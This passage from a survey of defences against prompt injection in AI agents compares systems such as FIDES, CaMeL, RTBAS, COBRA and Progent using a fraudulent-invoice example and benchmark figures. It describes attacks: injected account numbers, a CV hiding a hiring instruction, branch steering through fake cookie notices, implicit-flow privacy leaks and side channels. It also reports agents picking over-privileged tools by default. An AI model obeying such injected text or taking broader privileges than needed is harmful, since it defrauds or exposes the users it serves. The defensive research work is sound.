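This enforces the rule that the invoice may set the amount but not the payee. The thief can still try to make the isolated model answer yes to a bad invoice, or inflate the amount. Ordinary code would have to check the amount against the order.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

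Costa and colleagues divide tasks into three types. In the first, the same tool calls work whatever the data contains, as when an agent forwards the three latest emails. In the second, the calls are also fixed, but a model has to process the text between calls, for example to summarise the emails before sending them. In the third, the right next step depends on what the agent reads, as when it should create a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting.

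A perfect model could complete every task of the first two types under the tested policies. The third type is harder because the agent has to let untrusted data affect its decisions. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks of this type and the share of all tasks that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed without an attack.

| Environment | Tasks whose steps depend on the data | Completed without labels | Completed with labels, nothing hidden | Completed with FIDES |
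|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average completion rate across the four environments was 84% without labels, 42% with the basic rule and 50% with FIDES. The basic rule lowered completion only a little in the travel environment because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as they reveal nothing confidential. FIDES did worse there, mainly because GPT-4o used variables badly. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic rule grew from about 8 percentage points to 16.

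Better models will not remove all of the loss. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the payment by design once the agent has read the file. In another banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but left the amounts and dates visible because they were trusted. The model judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the untrusted descriptions.

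With AgentDojo's strongest standard attack, 152 injections succeeded against an agent with no defence. Against FIDES without policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the model could still reveal a hidden variable and act on it. With the checks, AgentDojo scored three as successful, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspection and counted none. Across all the planners they tested, they excluded attacks where the policy had blocked the call, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that only altered text the agent passed on. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, but an attacker could still have corrupted a summary.

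The labels also fitted the test unusually well, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. The initial labels were therefore never wrong, whereas in a real pipeline they can be. FIDES can restrict the form of an answer, for example to one bit, but the planner they tested did not, since few AgentDojo tasks needed it. So the results don't measure how well one-bit answers work in practice.

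### Over-tainting

Under the join rule, a label can rise but never fall. One untrusted email makes the context untrusted, which makes the next message untrusted, and a note saved from that message carries the label into later sessions. Soon nearly everything is labeled untrusted, and the label no longer distinguishes anything. Researchers call this over-tainting or label creep.

A developer can slow the spread of labels by arranging agents so that fewer of them see untrusted text. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this with random tasks and no language model. Some tool calls introduced a restrictive label, and every agent that received labelled context kept the label permanently. Utility loss was the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

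Layouts in which most agents could contact each other directly did best, because fewer intermediaries picked up the label. With five working agents and four label-introducing calls among the 20 in each task, a layout that sent all traffic between agents through a central orchestrator lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal layout. Adding agents reduced the loss, but the number of connections to monitor grew as fast as the square of the number of agents. Giving all the label-introducing tools to a few agents also helped.

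None of these changes removed the loss, even when agents communicated directly and only when the task required it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a safe way to lower labels. Their labels marked sensitive data, but joins work the same way for untrusted data. The loss may be larger or smaller in real work, since real tasks are not random.

### Passing on only the labels that matter

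Another approach is to drop the labels of inputs that had little effect on the output. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues look for a smaller set of inputs that produces an answer of similar quality. The system then generates the answer from that set and gives it only the labels of those inputs. In more than 85% of cases in an agent setting, this method improved on asking the model to predict the right label.

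This keeps most of the original guarantee. A document that was absent when the model generated the final answer cannot have supplied any of the answer's wording, and could only have affected which other documents the system kept. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *RTBAS* that this requires 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels.

RTBAS needs only one screening step before each message. The harness first divides the history into regions, such as the fields of an email, each with its own label. The system then works in four steps:

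1. A screener selects the regions that the next step depends on.
2. The system joins the labels of those regions into a label l.
3. It blanks out every region whose label is not ⊑ l, and the model generates its next tool call from what remains.
4. If l is too high for the tool's policy, the system asks the user to confirm the call.

One version of the screener is a language model that identifies the relevant regions. The other runs a small open model over the text, measures the attention from the output to each region, and passes these measurements to a trained classifier. The classifier was only 81% accurate on test data, which would be too low if the system relied on it to detect attacks.

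The third step makes such errors tolerable. If the screener wrongly treats a malicious email as irrelevant, the system blanks it out, so the model doesn't see it when choosing the tool call. If the screener wrongly treats a harmless email as relevant, the user gets an unnecessary request for confirmation. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that the screener's mistakes can reduce utility but not security. Their argument holds for text the model can read, but an email that influences the screener may still affect what else gets blanked out.

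On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. In one test case, a possible injection was in text the user had written, which the labels marked as trusted, so the system did not track it. Under attack, utility fell by less than 1% with the language-model screener and by 3% with the attention screener. Without an attack, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively. These figures treat every request for confirmation as refused, so utility would be higher if the user approved legitimate calls.

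The two versions did worse than average in the Slack environment, where they completed only 22% and 33% of tasks. Many Slack tasks ask the agent to read an untrusted web page and act on it, so the page is relevant and no screener can drop its label. The invoice is one such case. RTBAS also raised the cost of a banking task from 1.5 cents to about 3 cents, and the time from 4.4 seconds to about 9 seconds.

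### Reconstructing influence afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run instead of blocking actions during it. NeuroTaint builds a graph of how content moved from sources such as web pages, through tools and stored memory, to sensitive actions. The graph persists between sessions, so it can connect a report written on Thursday to a document the agent saved on Monday.

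For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint first compares the action's arguments with earlier sources by shared words and similarity of meaning, so it can link a paraphrase to its source even when the two share no phrase. If it finds no match, it runs a causal test, removing or changing the suspected source and checking whether the agent would still have taken the action. In one test case, a poisoned search result made an agent upload its findings to an outside server instead of running some code. The causal test can detect that influence even if none of the search result's text appears in the upload.

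Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built in 20 agent frameworks. Of the flows that NeuroTaint reported, 92.1% were real, and it found 93.5% of all the real ones. Together these rates give an F1 score of 0.928, where 1 is perfect. FIDES scored 0.522, but they used it as a detector that reports known paths from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. FIDES is designed to block actions, not to establish whether a particular document contributed to one, so its lower score doesn't mean that it lets more attacks through.

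NeuroTaint provides no guarantee about any particular run, and it missed about one in fifteen flows on its designers' own benchmark. The analysis adds only about a quarter of a second per unit of execution, but it comes too late to stop a payment. An accounts department could use it to find out which email supplied a false account number and what else that email affected.

### Measuring influence inside the model

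*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) define such an estimate mathematically in *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow). Their estimate measures how much the model's next token would change if the numbers that represent a passage changed slightly.

Let δ be a small random change to the passage's embeddings, with variance τ in each direction, and let Y be the next token. The true flow is the mutual information I(δ; Y), which measures how much Y reveals about δ. It is zero if the change has no effect on the token. Calculating it exactly is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues use the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each number in the model's hidden state changes as each number in the passage changes. They combine it into a matrix:

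M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J

W converts the hidden state into a score for every possible token, and F describes how sensitive the token probabilities are to those scores. Their measure is:

GIF(τ) = ½ log det(Id + τM)

Here Id is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. They prove that, for a model that behaves smoothly near the prompt:

I(δ; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. A computer has checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

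In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. By GIF's measure, the hidden instruction contributed 82 bits of flow to the recommendation, the hiring criteria in the system prompt contributed 27, and everything else contributed 16.

Štorek and colleagues compared GIF with the attention method from RTBAS by using each to rank the tokens that most influenced each tool call, then counting how many of the top tokens belonged to an injection. They tested how well this count separated AgentDojo runs in which the attack succeeded from the other runs. With the top five tokens, a randomly chosen successful attack had a 0.75 chance of having a higher count than a randomly chosen other run under GIF, compared with 0.56 under attention. With the top 50, the chances were 0.91 and 0.84. The test relied on AgentDojo's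 record of which tokens were malicious, which a real system wouldn't have.

A practical version therefore shows the most influential passages to a language model, which decides whether to allow the call. On two benchmarks, the small model Qwen3 8B did as well with three passages as GPT-5.5 did with the entire history, at less than an eightieth of the cost. But the decision again depends on a model's judgement of text that an attacker may have written.

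The guarantee is also much narrower than the join rule's. It covers only tiny changes around the actual text, whereas an attacker can replace whole words and numbers, so a low score does not prove that a different email would have led to the same payment. GIF also needs access to a model's internals. For closed models, Štorek and colleagues suggest running a small open model on the same text, which changed the F1 score by at most 0.7 points in their tests. But the proof then applies to the small model, not to the one that controls the agent.

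A high score does not prove an attack either. The amount in a payment should depend heavily on the invoice, so a genuine amount could score as high as a false account number.

### Implicit flows

In an explicit flow, untrusted content ends up in a value, perhaps after rewording. In an implicit flow, untrusted content determines whether or how something happens without appearing in the result. Here is a short example in program form:

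pay_today = no
if the invoice is marked urgent: pay_today = yes

The word "yes" comes from the trusted program, so a tracker that follows only copied values would label pay_today as trusted, even though whoever wrote the invoice chose its value.

FIDES catches some of these cases. If the model reads the invoice directly, the context becomes untrusted, and so does any tool call that follows. But FIDES changes a stored record's label only when a tool writes to the record, so it misses cases where untrusted content leads the agent not to act. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the assistant to put a supplier on hold unless the supplier's email explains a late delivery. The email gives a false explanation, so the assistant leaves the record alone, and the record keeps its trusted label. The next day, another session checks the record, finds only trusted labels and no hold, and pays the supplier.

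Yes-or-no answers can also add up, and about 27 of them can specify any eight-digit account number. In FIDES, the join of two yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't record how many bits the agent has seen. An agent doing honest work has no reason to ask for an account number one bit at a time, but a policy that allows single bits does not by itself limit how many the agent receives.

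Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantee covers only explicit flows. Noninterference, a stronger property, requires that changing the protected inputs never changes what an observer sees. They consider it too restrictive for agents, because it would in effect forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something secret. Developers of web browsers and phone security tools have accepted the same compromise.

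*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026), a study of privacy leakage, shows how an attacker can exploit implicit flows. In one attack, an outsider asked a personal agent to clean up a shared page that mixed true and invented private facts. The agent wrote nothing confidential, but the entries it declined to delete revealed which facts were true. Another attack presented the request for private information as joint work on a document, and a third made the request through one channel and collected the answer through another. Against a defence that told the model to check identity and consent, the three attacks obtained 44% to 76% of the private items. Earlier attacks had obtained 2% to 3%.

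Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner and sends every write or share through a program outside the model's context. If the program cannot determine whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, it calls a separate model that sees only the records and the output, not the attacker's conversation. Across all tests, FlowSeal limited leakage to between 0% and 3.3% of items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. With live Gmail and Notion accounts, it cut leakage through the clean-up request to zero, from 34.7% under an earlier defence. The study excluded prompt injection, so these figures cover confidentiality but not who may direct the agent.

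Programming-language researchers have a standard treatment for implicit flows, which is to give the current branch of a program a label of its own. *SPA* (2026) applies it to agents. For a step s that uses the values x₁ to xₙ, the label is:

label(s) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

The term pc (program counter) is the label of the conditions that led to this step. In the short program above, the condition depends on the invoice, so pc is U inside the branch and pay_today becomes untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses a similar label and proves a probabilistic form of noninterference. It also warns that ignoring control flow gives the weakest protection where data and control are interchangeable, as they can be in the text of an agent's context.

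These rules need explicit branches. When a model reads an invoice and decides what to do next, there is no explicit branch to label, so a tracker can only mark everything that follows as untrusted. Systems such as CaMeL first have a model write the steps as a program, which gives the tracker separate values and branches to label.

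## Fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

If a model plans every step before the agent reads any untrusted text, that text can't add a step. The agent may still read a fraudulent email later, but it has already decided what to do with the email. The designs based on this idea divide the work between two models.

### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison proposed the first such design, the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores the results. A request to summarise the latest email works like this:

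1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

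An instruction in the email might take over the quarantined model completely, but that model can't send or delete anything. Willison allows its answer to pass directly to the privileged model only when the answer must come from a fixed list and the controller has checked that it does.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and one bug that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

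The pattern also has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it follows exactly the steps the privileged model planned.

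Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text protects the control flow (which actions run, and in what order) but not the data flow (the values those actions use). An assistant that plans to find the account number on an invoice and pay it would still pay an attacker who had replaced that number with their own.

### How CaMeL works

The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL, adds protection for the values. They described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), whose first author, Edoardo Debenedetti, also led the work on AgentDojo. CaMeL handles a request in five steps:

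1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls itself.
3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format such as a number or an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches a capability to every value. This is a tag that records the value's sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions, as in other taint tracking.
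5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that inspects the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example policy for changing a password. The policy allows the call if the new password comes from a trusted source. Otherwise it denies the call and states that the password does not come from the user. Parts of a single result can also have different tags. For example, a calendar event's readers are the user and the people invited, and its description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it.

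CaMeL's restrictions on Python make programs easier to track but rule out some ordinary code. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a CaMeL program can't define its own functions. The privileged model also has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents that exchange messages, found that developers therefore have to add the format of each tool's output to the tool's description.

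### The invoice as a program

For the bookkeeper's request to pay an invoice that matches its purchase order, the privileged model might write this program, shown here in simplified form:

```
supplier = "Northgate Paper"
invoice  = find_latest_invoice(supplier)
order    = get_purchase_order(supplier)
amount   = ask_quarantined("Find the total due", invoice, Number)
account  = get_supplier_account(supplier)
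if amount <= order.amount_left:
    pay(account, amount)
```

The interpreter could mark the values as follows:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| supplier | The bookkeeper's request | Anyone |
| invoice | Whoever sent the email | The company, the supplier and the bank |
| order | The company's records | The company and the supplier |
| amount | Whoever sent the email, through the quarantined model | The company, the supplier and the bank |
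| account | The company's supplier records | The company, the supplier and the bank |

As with FIDES, the payment policy would allow an untrusted amount but not an untrusted account. The thief's account number never enters the program. If the privileged model had written a line that takes the account number from the invoice, the number's tag would list the email's sender as a source, and the policy would block the payment.

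The comparison near the end of the program limits an inflated amount to what the order allows. It also creates an implicit flow, because whether the payment happens depends on the amount, but a policy forbidding that flow would block legitimate invoices too.

### Results on AgentDojo

The latest version of the CaMeL paper reports that the system completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The first version, from March 2025, reported 67%. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

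*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that two injections succeeded in the CaMeL paper's evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document that asked for a payment. CaMeL's designers don't count this among the attacks they try to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring code counted the attacker's text in the answer as a successful attack.

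Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policy checks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*'s runs with the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL with the checks off, and none succeeded with them on. But the checks also block legitimate work, and outside tests have found completion rates much lower than 77%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks.

### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

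A request to read a file and follow the instructions in it is as difficult for a fixed plan as for FIDES, because the steps are in the file.

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes two runs, with the policies off, in which a model got around the protection of a fixed plan. Asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the model wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool, so that the file's contents could determine which tool ran. The program was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but it gave whoever wrote the file as much control as they would have over an ordinary agent. A fixed plan therefore limits an attacker only to the extent that it restricts what untrusted text can determine.

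### Who writes the policies

Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for every tool that can do harm, which the CaMeL paper describes as an important limitation. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through. He hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. A system can also ask the user to approve each call that a policy blocks, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them all.

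Policies that are sensible individually can also fail together, which *SoK* (2026) lists as a limitation of CaMeL. For example, one policy might let the assistant copy supplier details into a project folder, and another might let it share project folders with contractors. Together, the two would let contractors see the suppliers' details.

*Conflux*, by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, needs no separate set of policies because it checks the permissions an organisation already has. If Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record from a report by Ben, both Ava and Ben must have permission to make the update. Applied literally, this rule would block the invoice payment because the supplier has no permission to pay from the company's account. In the AgentDojo runs, agents only read data, so the results don't yet show how the rule affects agents that take actions.

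### Side channels

The CaMeL paper also acknowledges side channels, which reveal private data through something other than the values a tool receives. Suppose a program fetches an outside web page once for every overdue invoice. The page's address contains nothing private, so the policy allows each call, but the page's owner can learn how many invoices are overdue by counting the visits. Errors can also reveal information. If a program stops when a record is missing, an outsider who expected its next message can infer that the record is missing.

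*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that a program's running time can reveal private data even under strong data-flow controls. It suggests an interpreter whose running time doesn't depend on private data, and a smaller planning language in which errors can't change the program's control flow. Both changes protect confidentiality, so they would do little to help in the invoice example.

### Harm from text alone

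Neither the dual-LLM pattern nor CaMeL ensures that the quarantined model's output is true. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the correct plan is to show them whatever the quarantined model writes, and an attacker who controls that model can use the summary to deceive them. In Willison's 2023 example, the summary persuades the user to copy scrambled text containing their private data into an outside website. The assistant takes no forbidden action, since the user does the copying.

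A false summary could also state that the supplier has changed banks and ask the bookkeeper to update the account number. If she did, the new number would be in the company's own supplier records, and CaMeL's payment policy would accept it. A system could warn her that the summary is based on an outsider's email, but a policy on tool calls can't check whether the summary is accurate. Willison is generally sceptical of using models to catch injections, but thinks a model that warns users about this kind of manipulation might help, because a false alarm would do little harm.

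### Plans that use yesterday's results

CaMeL's tags can also be lost when work continues over several requests. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* points out that this happens once a value enters the model's conversation, for example in a summary. *SPA* gives an example similar to the invoice case. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and keep its details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planning model reads the stored invoice to work out which one the user means, it also reads any instructions the invoice contains.

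SPA stores each result as a value, its labels and a description. The planner sees only the description, which gives the result's format, what it represents and which request produced it. The planner wrote the part about what the result represents when it made the earlier plan, so an attacker's text could not have influenced that part. The value keeps its original labels when the new plan retrieves it.

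In SPA, a plan is a list of steps in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, show something to the user, branch and loop. Before any tool runs, an ordinary program works out the labels for the whole plan, including those that come from branches, and rejects the plan if a step breaks the rules. SPA doesn't ask the planner to try again, because its designers worry that the planner could keep changing an unsafe plan until it passed.

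They tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five linked requests. All the runs used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model:

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request per task | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request per task | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Linked requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

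Fixing the plan provides nearly all the protection against these attacks, and the label checks cause most of the lost work. With the checks on, SPA rejected about 53% of the plans in the single-request test. The 0.2% in the last row is about two of 949 runs, and AgentDojo counted two travel runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected their plans.

The rejections occur partly because SPA requires the same level of trust for all of a tool's inputs. An untrusted amount would therefore block a payment even if the account came from the company's records. CaMeL's policies can treat the amount and the account differently. The SPA paper suggests separate requirements for each input as future work.

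The planner could usually find the stored results it needed from their descriptions alone. When an earlier request had stored a suitable result, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Showing the planner the stored values as well raised completion without label checks from 62.5% to 65.9%, and attack success from 0.3% to 0.6%. The small rise in attack success is weak evidence about the danger of stored instructions, because the attack in these tests was not designed to take effect in a later request.

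SPA can also hide the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, since an attacker may have written them. The planner then invents the tools it needs, and a later step matches them to real ones. This matching failed in about three-quarters of runs, and the completion rate without label checks fell from 53.0% to 14.1%.

### Programs that can respond to what they read

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) drops the requirement to plan everything in advance. Its system, ELBA, has the agent write programs in Haskell, a language with strict types. A type specifies what kind of value something is and, in Haskell, also what a piece of code may do, such as write to a file. Before a program runs, a checker rejects it if its types don't fit.

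A developer expresses a policy by choosing the types. For the invoice, the payment function could accept only a SupplierAccount, and only a lookup in the supplier records could produce one. If an agent took an account number from an email, it would have ordinary text, so its program would fail the check.

A program can also start a sub-agent, which reads some data and writes another program based on it. The sub-agent works under the same types as its parent or stricter ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for all correctly typed programs still holds when models write parts of them, as long as every part passes the type check. ELBA handles policies about who influenced what by adding an existing Haskell library that tracks labels while the program runs.

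They compared ELBA with CaMeL on the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack environment, where many steps depend on what the agent reads. The table shows how many tasks each system completed without an attack:

| Model | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
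| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

With policies on, ELBA scored roughly twice as high as CaMeL but still completed fewer than half of the tasks. Some of its lead may come from the policies, since Zhou and colleagues gave ELBA a new kind of policy that lowers an agent's privileges to those of whatever source it has read. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model again after reading data.

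Every model resisted all 105 standard attacks in both systems, even with policies off, so those attacks could not test the policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case for ELBA by replacing a sub-agent's task with the attacker's text whenever that sub-agent received an injection. With policies off, 15% to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies on, none of the 735 attacks on each model did.

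### Checking the whole plan

CaMeL checks each tool call when the agent makes it, so it detects a missing approval only at the step that needs it, after the agent has done all the earlier work. It also has no natural way to require a later action. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, extends CaMeL by checking the whole program before it runs.

CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of its possible paths and marks each value's source. A standard verification tool then tests every path against rules in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. For the accounts assistant, a company could write:

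A[ ¬pay U order_checked ]

A means "on every path", ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the assistant may not pay until it has checked the purchase order. If a plan breaks a rule, the tool returns a path that shows how, and CaMeLoT prompts the privileged model to repair the plan. This happens before the agent reads any untrusted text for the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The others depend on facts that emerge only during the run, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to enforce them. The team also wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts, such as one that disconnects a computer from the network without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because the team mostly chose violations that CaMeL's policies can't describe.

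The map leaves out the conditions on branches and loops and treats every choice as possible. A check that uses the map may therefore reject a safe plan because of a path the program would never take.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request and use them to reject a plan that is safe but doesn't do what the user asked. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, identified exactly the required actions for 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. In the other 12, a rule could require an action the user didn't ask for or omit one they did.

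### Agents that operate a screen

Fixing a plan is harder for an agent that uses a mouse and keyboard, because the planner has to write the plan without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), the planner writes branches for every situation it predicts. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, a check compares the description with a condition such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the interpreter takes the matching branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

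Foerster and colleagues tested this on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed with no defence, the version with a fixed plan completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. This version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again after every step, used 29.6 times as many.

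Branches in the plan allow a new kind of attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice. The plan has a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The attacker has made the agent take the wrong branch without adding a step to the plan. CaMeL's policies don't help much here, because the same click could open a tab or confirm a bank transfer. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but attacks got past both defences.

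*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a system that instead checks what a click does. Before COBRA reads anything untrusted, its planner lists the websites, operations and values that each branch may use. Ordinary programs then compare every web request and tool call with the list for the current branch. If a sensitive value is missing and no approved source can supply it, COBRA asks the user for it during planning.

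In their benchmark, branch steering and related attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against a dual-LLM agent. COBRA kept 97% of the dual-LLM agent's performance on harmless tasks and stopped all 199 attacks, partly because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it breaks a constraint that COBRA is meant to enforce.

The protection also depends on how much information COBRA has about a website. On WASP, an earlier benchmark, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded when COBRA had only a list of sites the agent could visit, because those attacks misused a permitted site. With an approved list of each site's operations, none succeeded. Few websites publish such a list, so users would have to rely on a generated one that somebody has reviewed.

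A capable model still completes considerably fewer tasks when it plans without seeing the screen. On 361 computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. The small model UI-TARS improved from 23.5% to 36.8% with COBRA because GPT-5 did its planning.

COBRA can't check a value that never appears in a request. If an online shop's checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or a customer review could show a false one. It also can't judge the meaning of free text, so it can't distinguish a fair answer from abuse that an attacker dictated if both are sent as comments to the same page.

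## Limiting what an influenced agent may do

Fixed plans restrict what untrusted text can influence. A developer can also accept that such text may mislead the model, and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. A false account number can then mislead the accounts assistant without causing a loss, as long as no program will send money to that account.

### A check on every tool call

This approach is based on two old principles of computer security. Least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every use of a permission instead of relying on one login at the start. Surapani and colleagues place the check at the tool call, where a model's text turns into an action on another system.

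Models don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges a task needs, even when nobody is attacking them. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a choice between narrow skills and broader ones that could do the same job. GPT-5.5 failed on 51.2% of 600 requests, either by choosing a skill with more privilege than necessary or by giving no usable answer. When it had to choose tools within an assigned skill, it failed on 62.5% of 1,543 requests. The lowest failure rates were 35.5% for skills (Claude Opus 4.7) and 45.2% for tools (Qwen 3.6-Max).

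The prompts did not ask the models to minimise privilege, and the broader tools were often easier to use because they needed fewer details. The rates therefore describe the models' default behaviour, not what they could do if asked. But an agent that picks the broader tool by default lets an attacker who influences it do more, which is a good reason to have another program set the limits.

### Progent's rules

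Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, express those limits as rules that an ordinary program checks before each tool call. A rule allows or forbids one tool, under conditions on the values passed to it. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a pattern of text. For the accounts assistant, a policy might contain these two rules, in simplified form:

```
forbid pay when not (account in approved_accounts), fallback: ask the user
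allow  pay when amount <= 8000
```

The program checks the forbid rules first and then the allow rules, and it blocks any call that matches neither. After blocking a call, Progent follows the fallback, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try another way. The check doesn't use a model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

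A company can write permanent rules like the first one, and task-specific rules cannot override these prohibitions. Writing task-specific rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and the list of tools.

Sometimes the user's request doesn't contain enough information to set the right policy. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list contains instructions to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. Progent updates the policy in two steps. A model first decides, without seeing the result of the latest tool call, whether that call could make an update necessary. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

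The result may contain an attacker's text, so a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Shi and colleagues call this a narrowing. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. In the example, adding the mail and Slack tools is an expansion, while limiting Slack posts to the user's own account is a narrowing. If a planted instruction causes the model to add a tool for sending email, the solver also classifies that as an expansion. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

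The guarantee depends on how narrow the first policy is. Suppose the bookkeeper doesn't name an account and the first policy allows payments to any account. An update that restricts payments to the thief's account, copied from the invoice, narrows the policy, so it would take effect without anyone's approval. A permanent rule listing the approved accounts would still block the payment.

### What Progent achieved

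On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks they considered outside Progent's scope, which only steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel.

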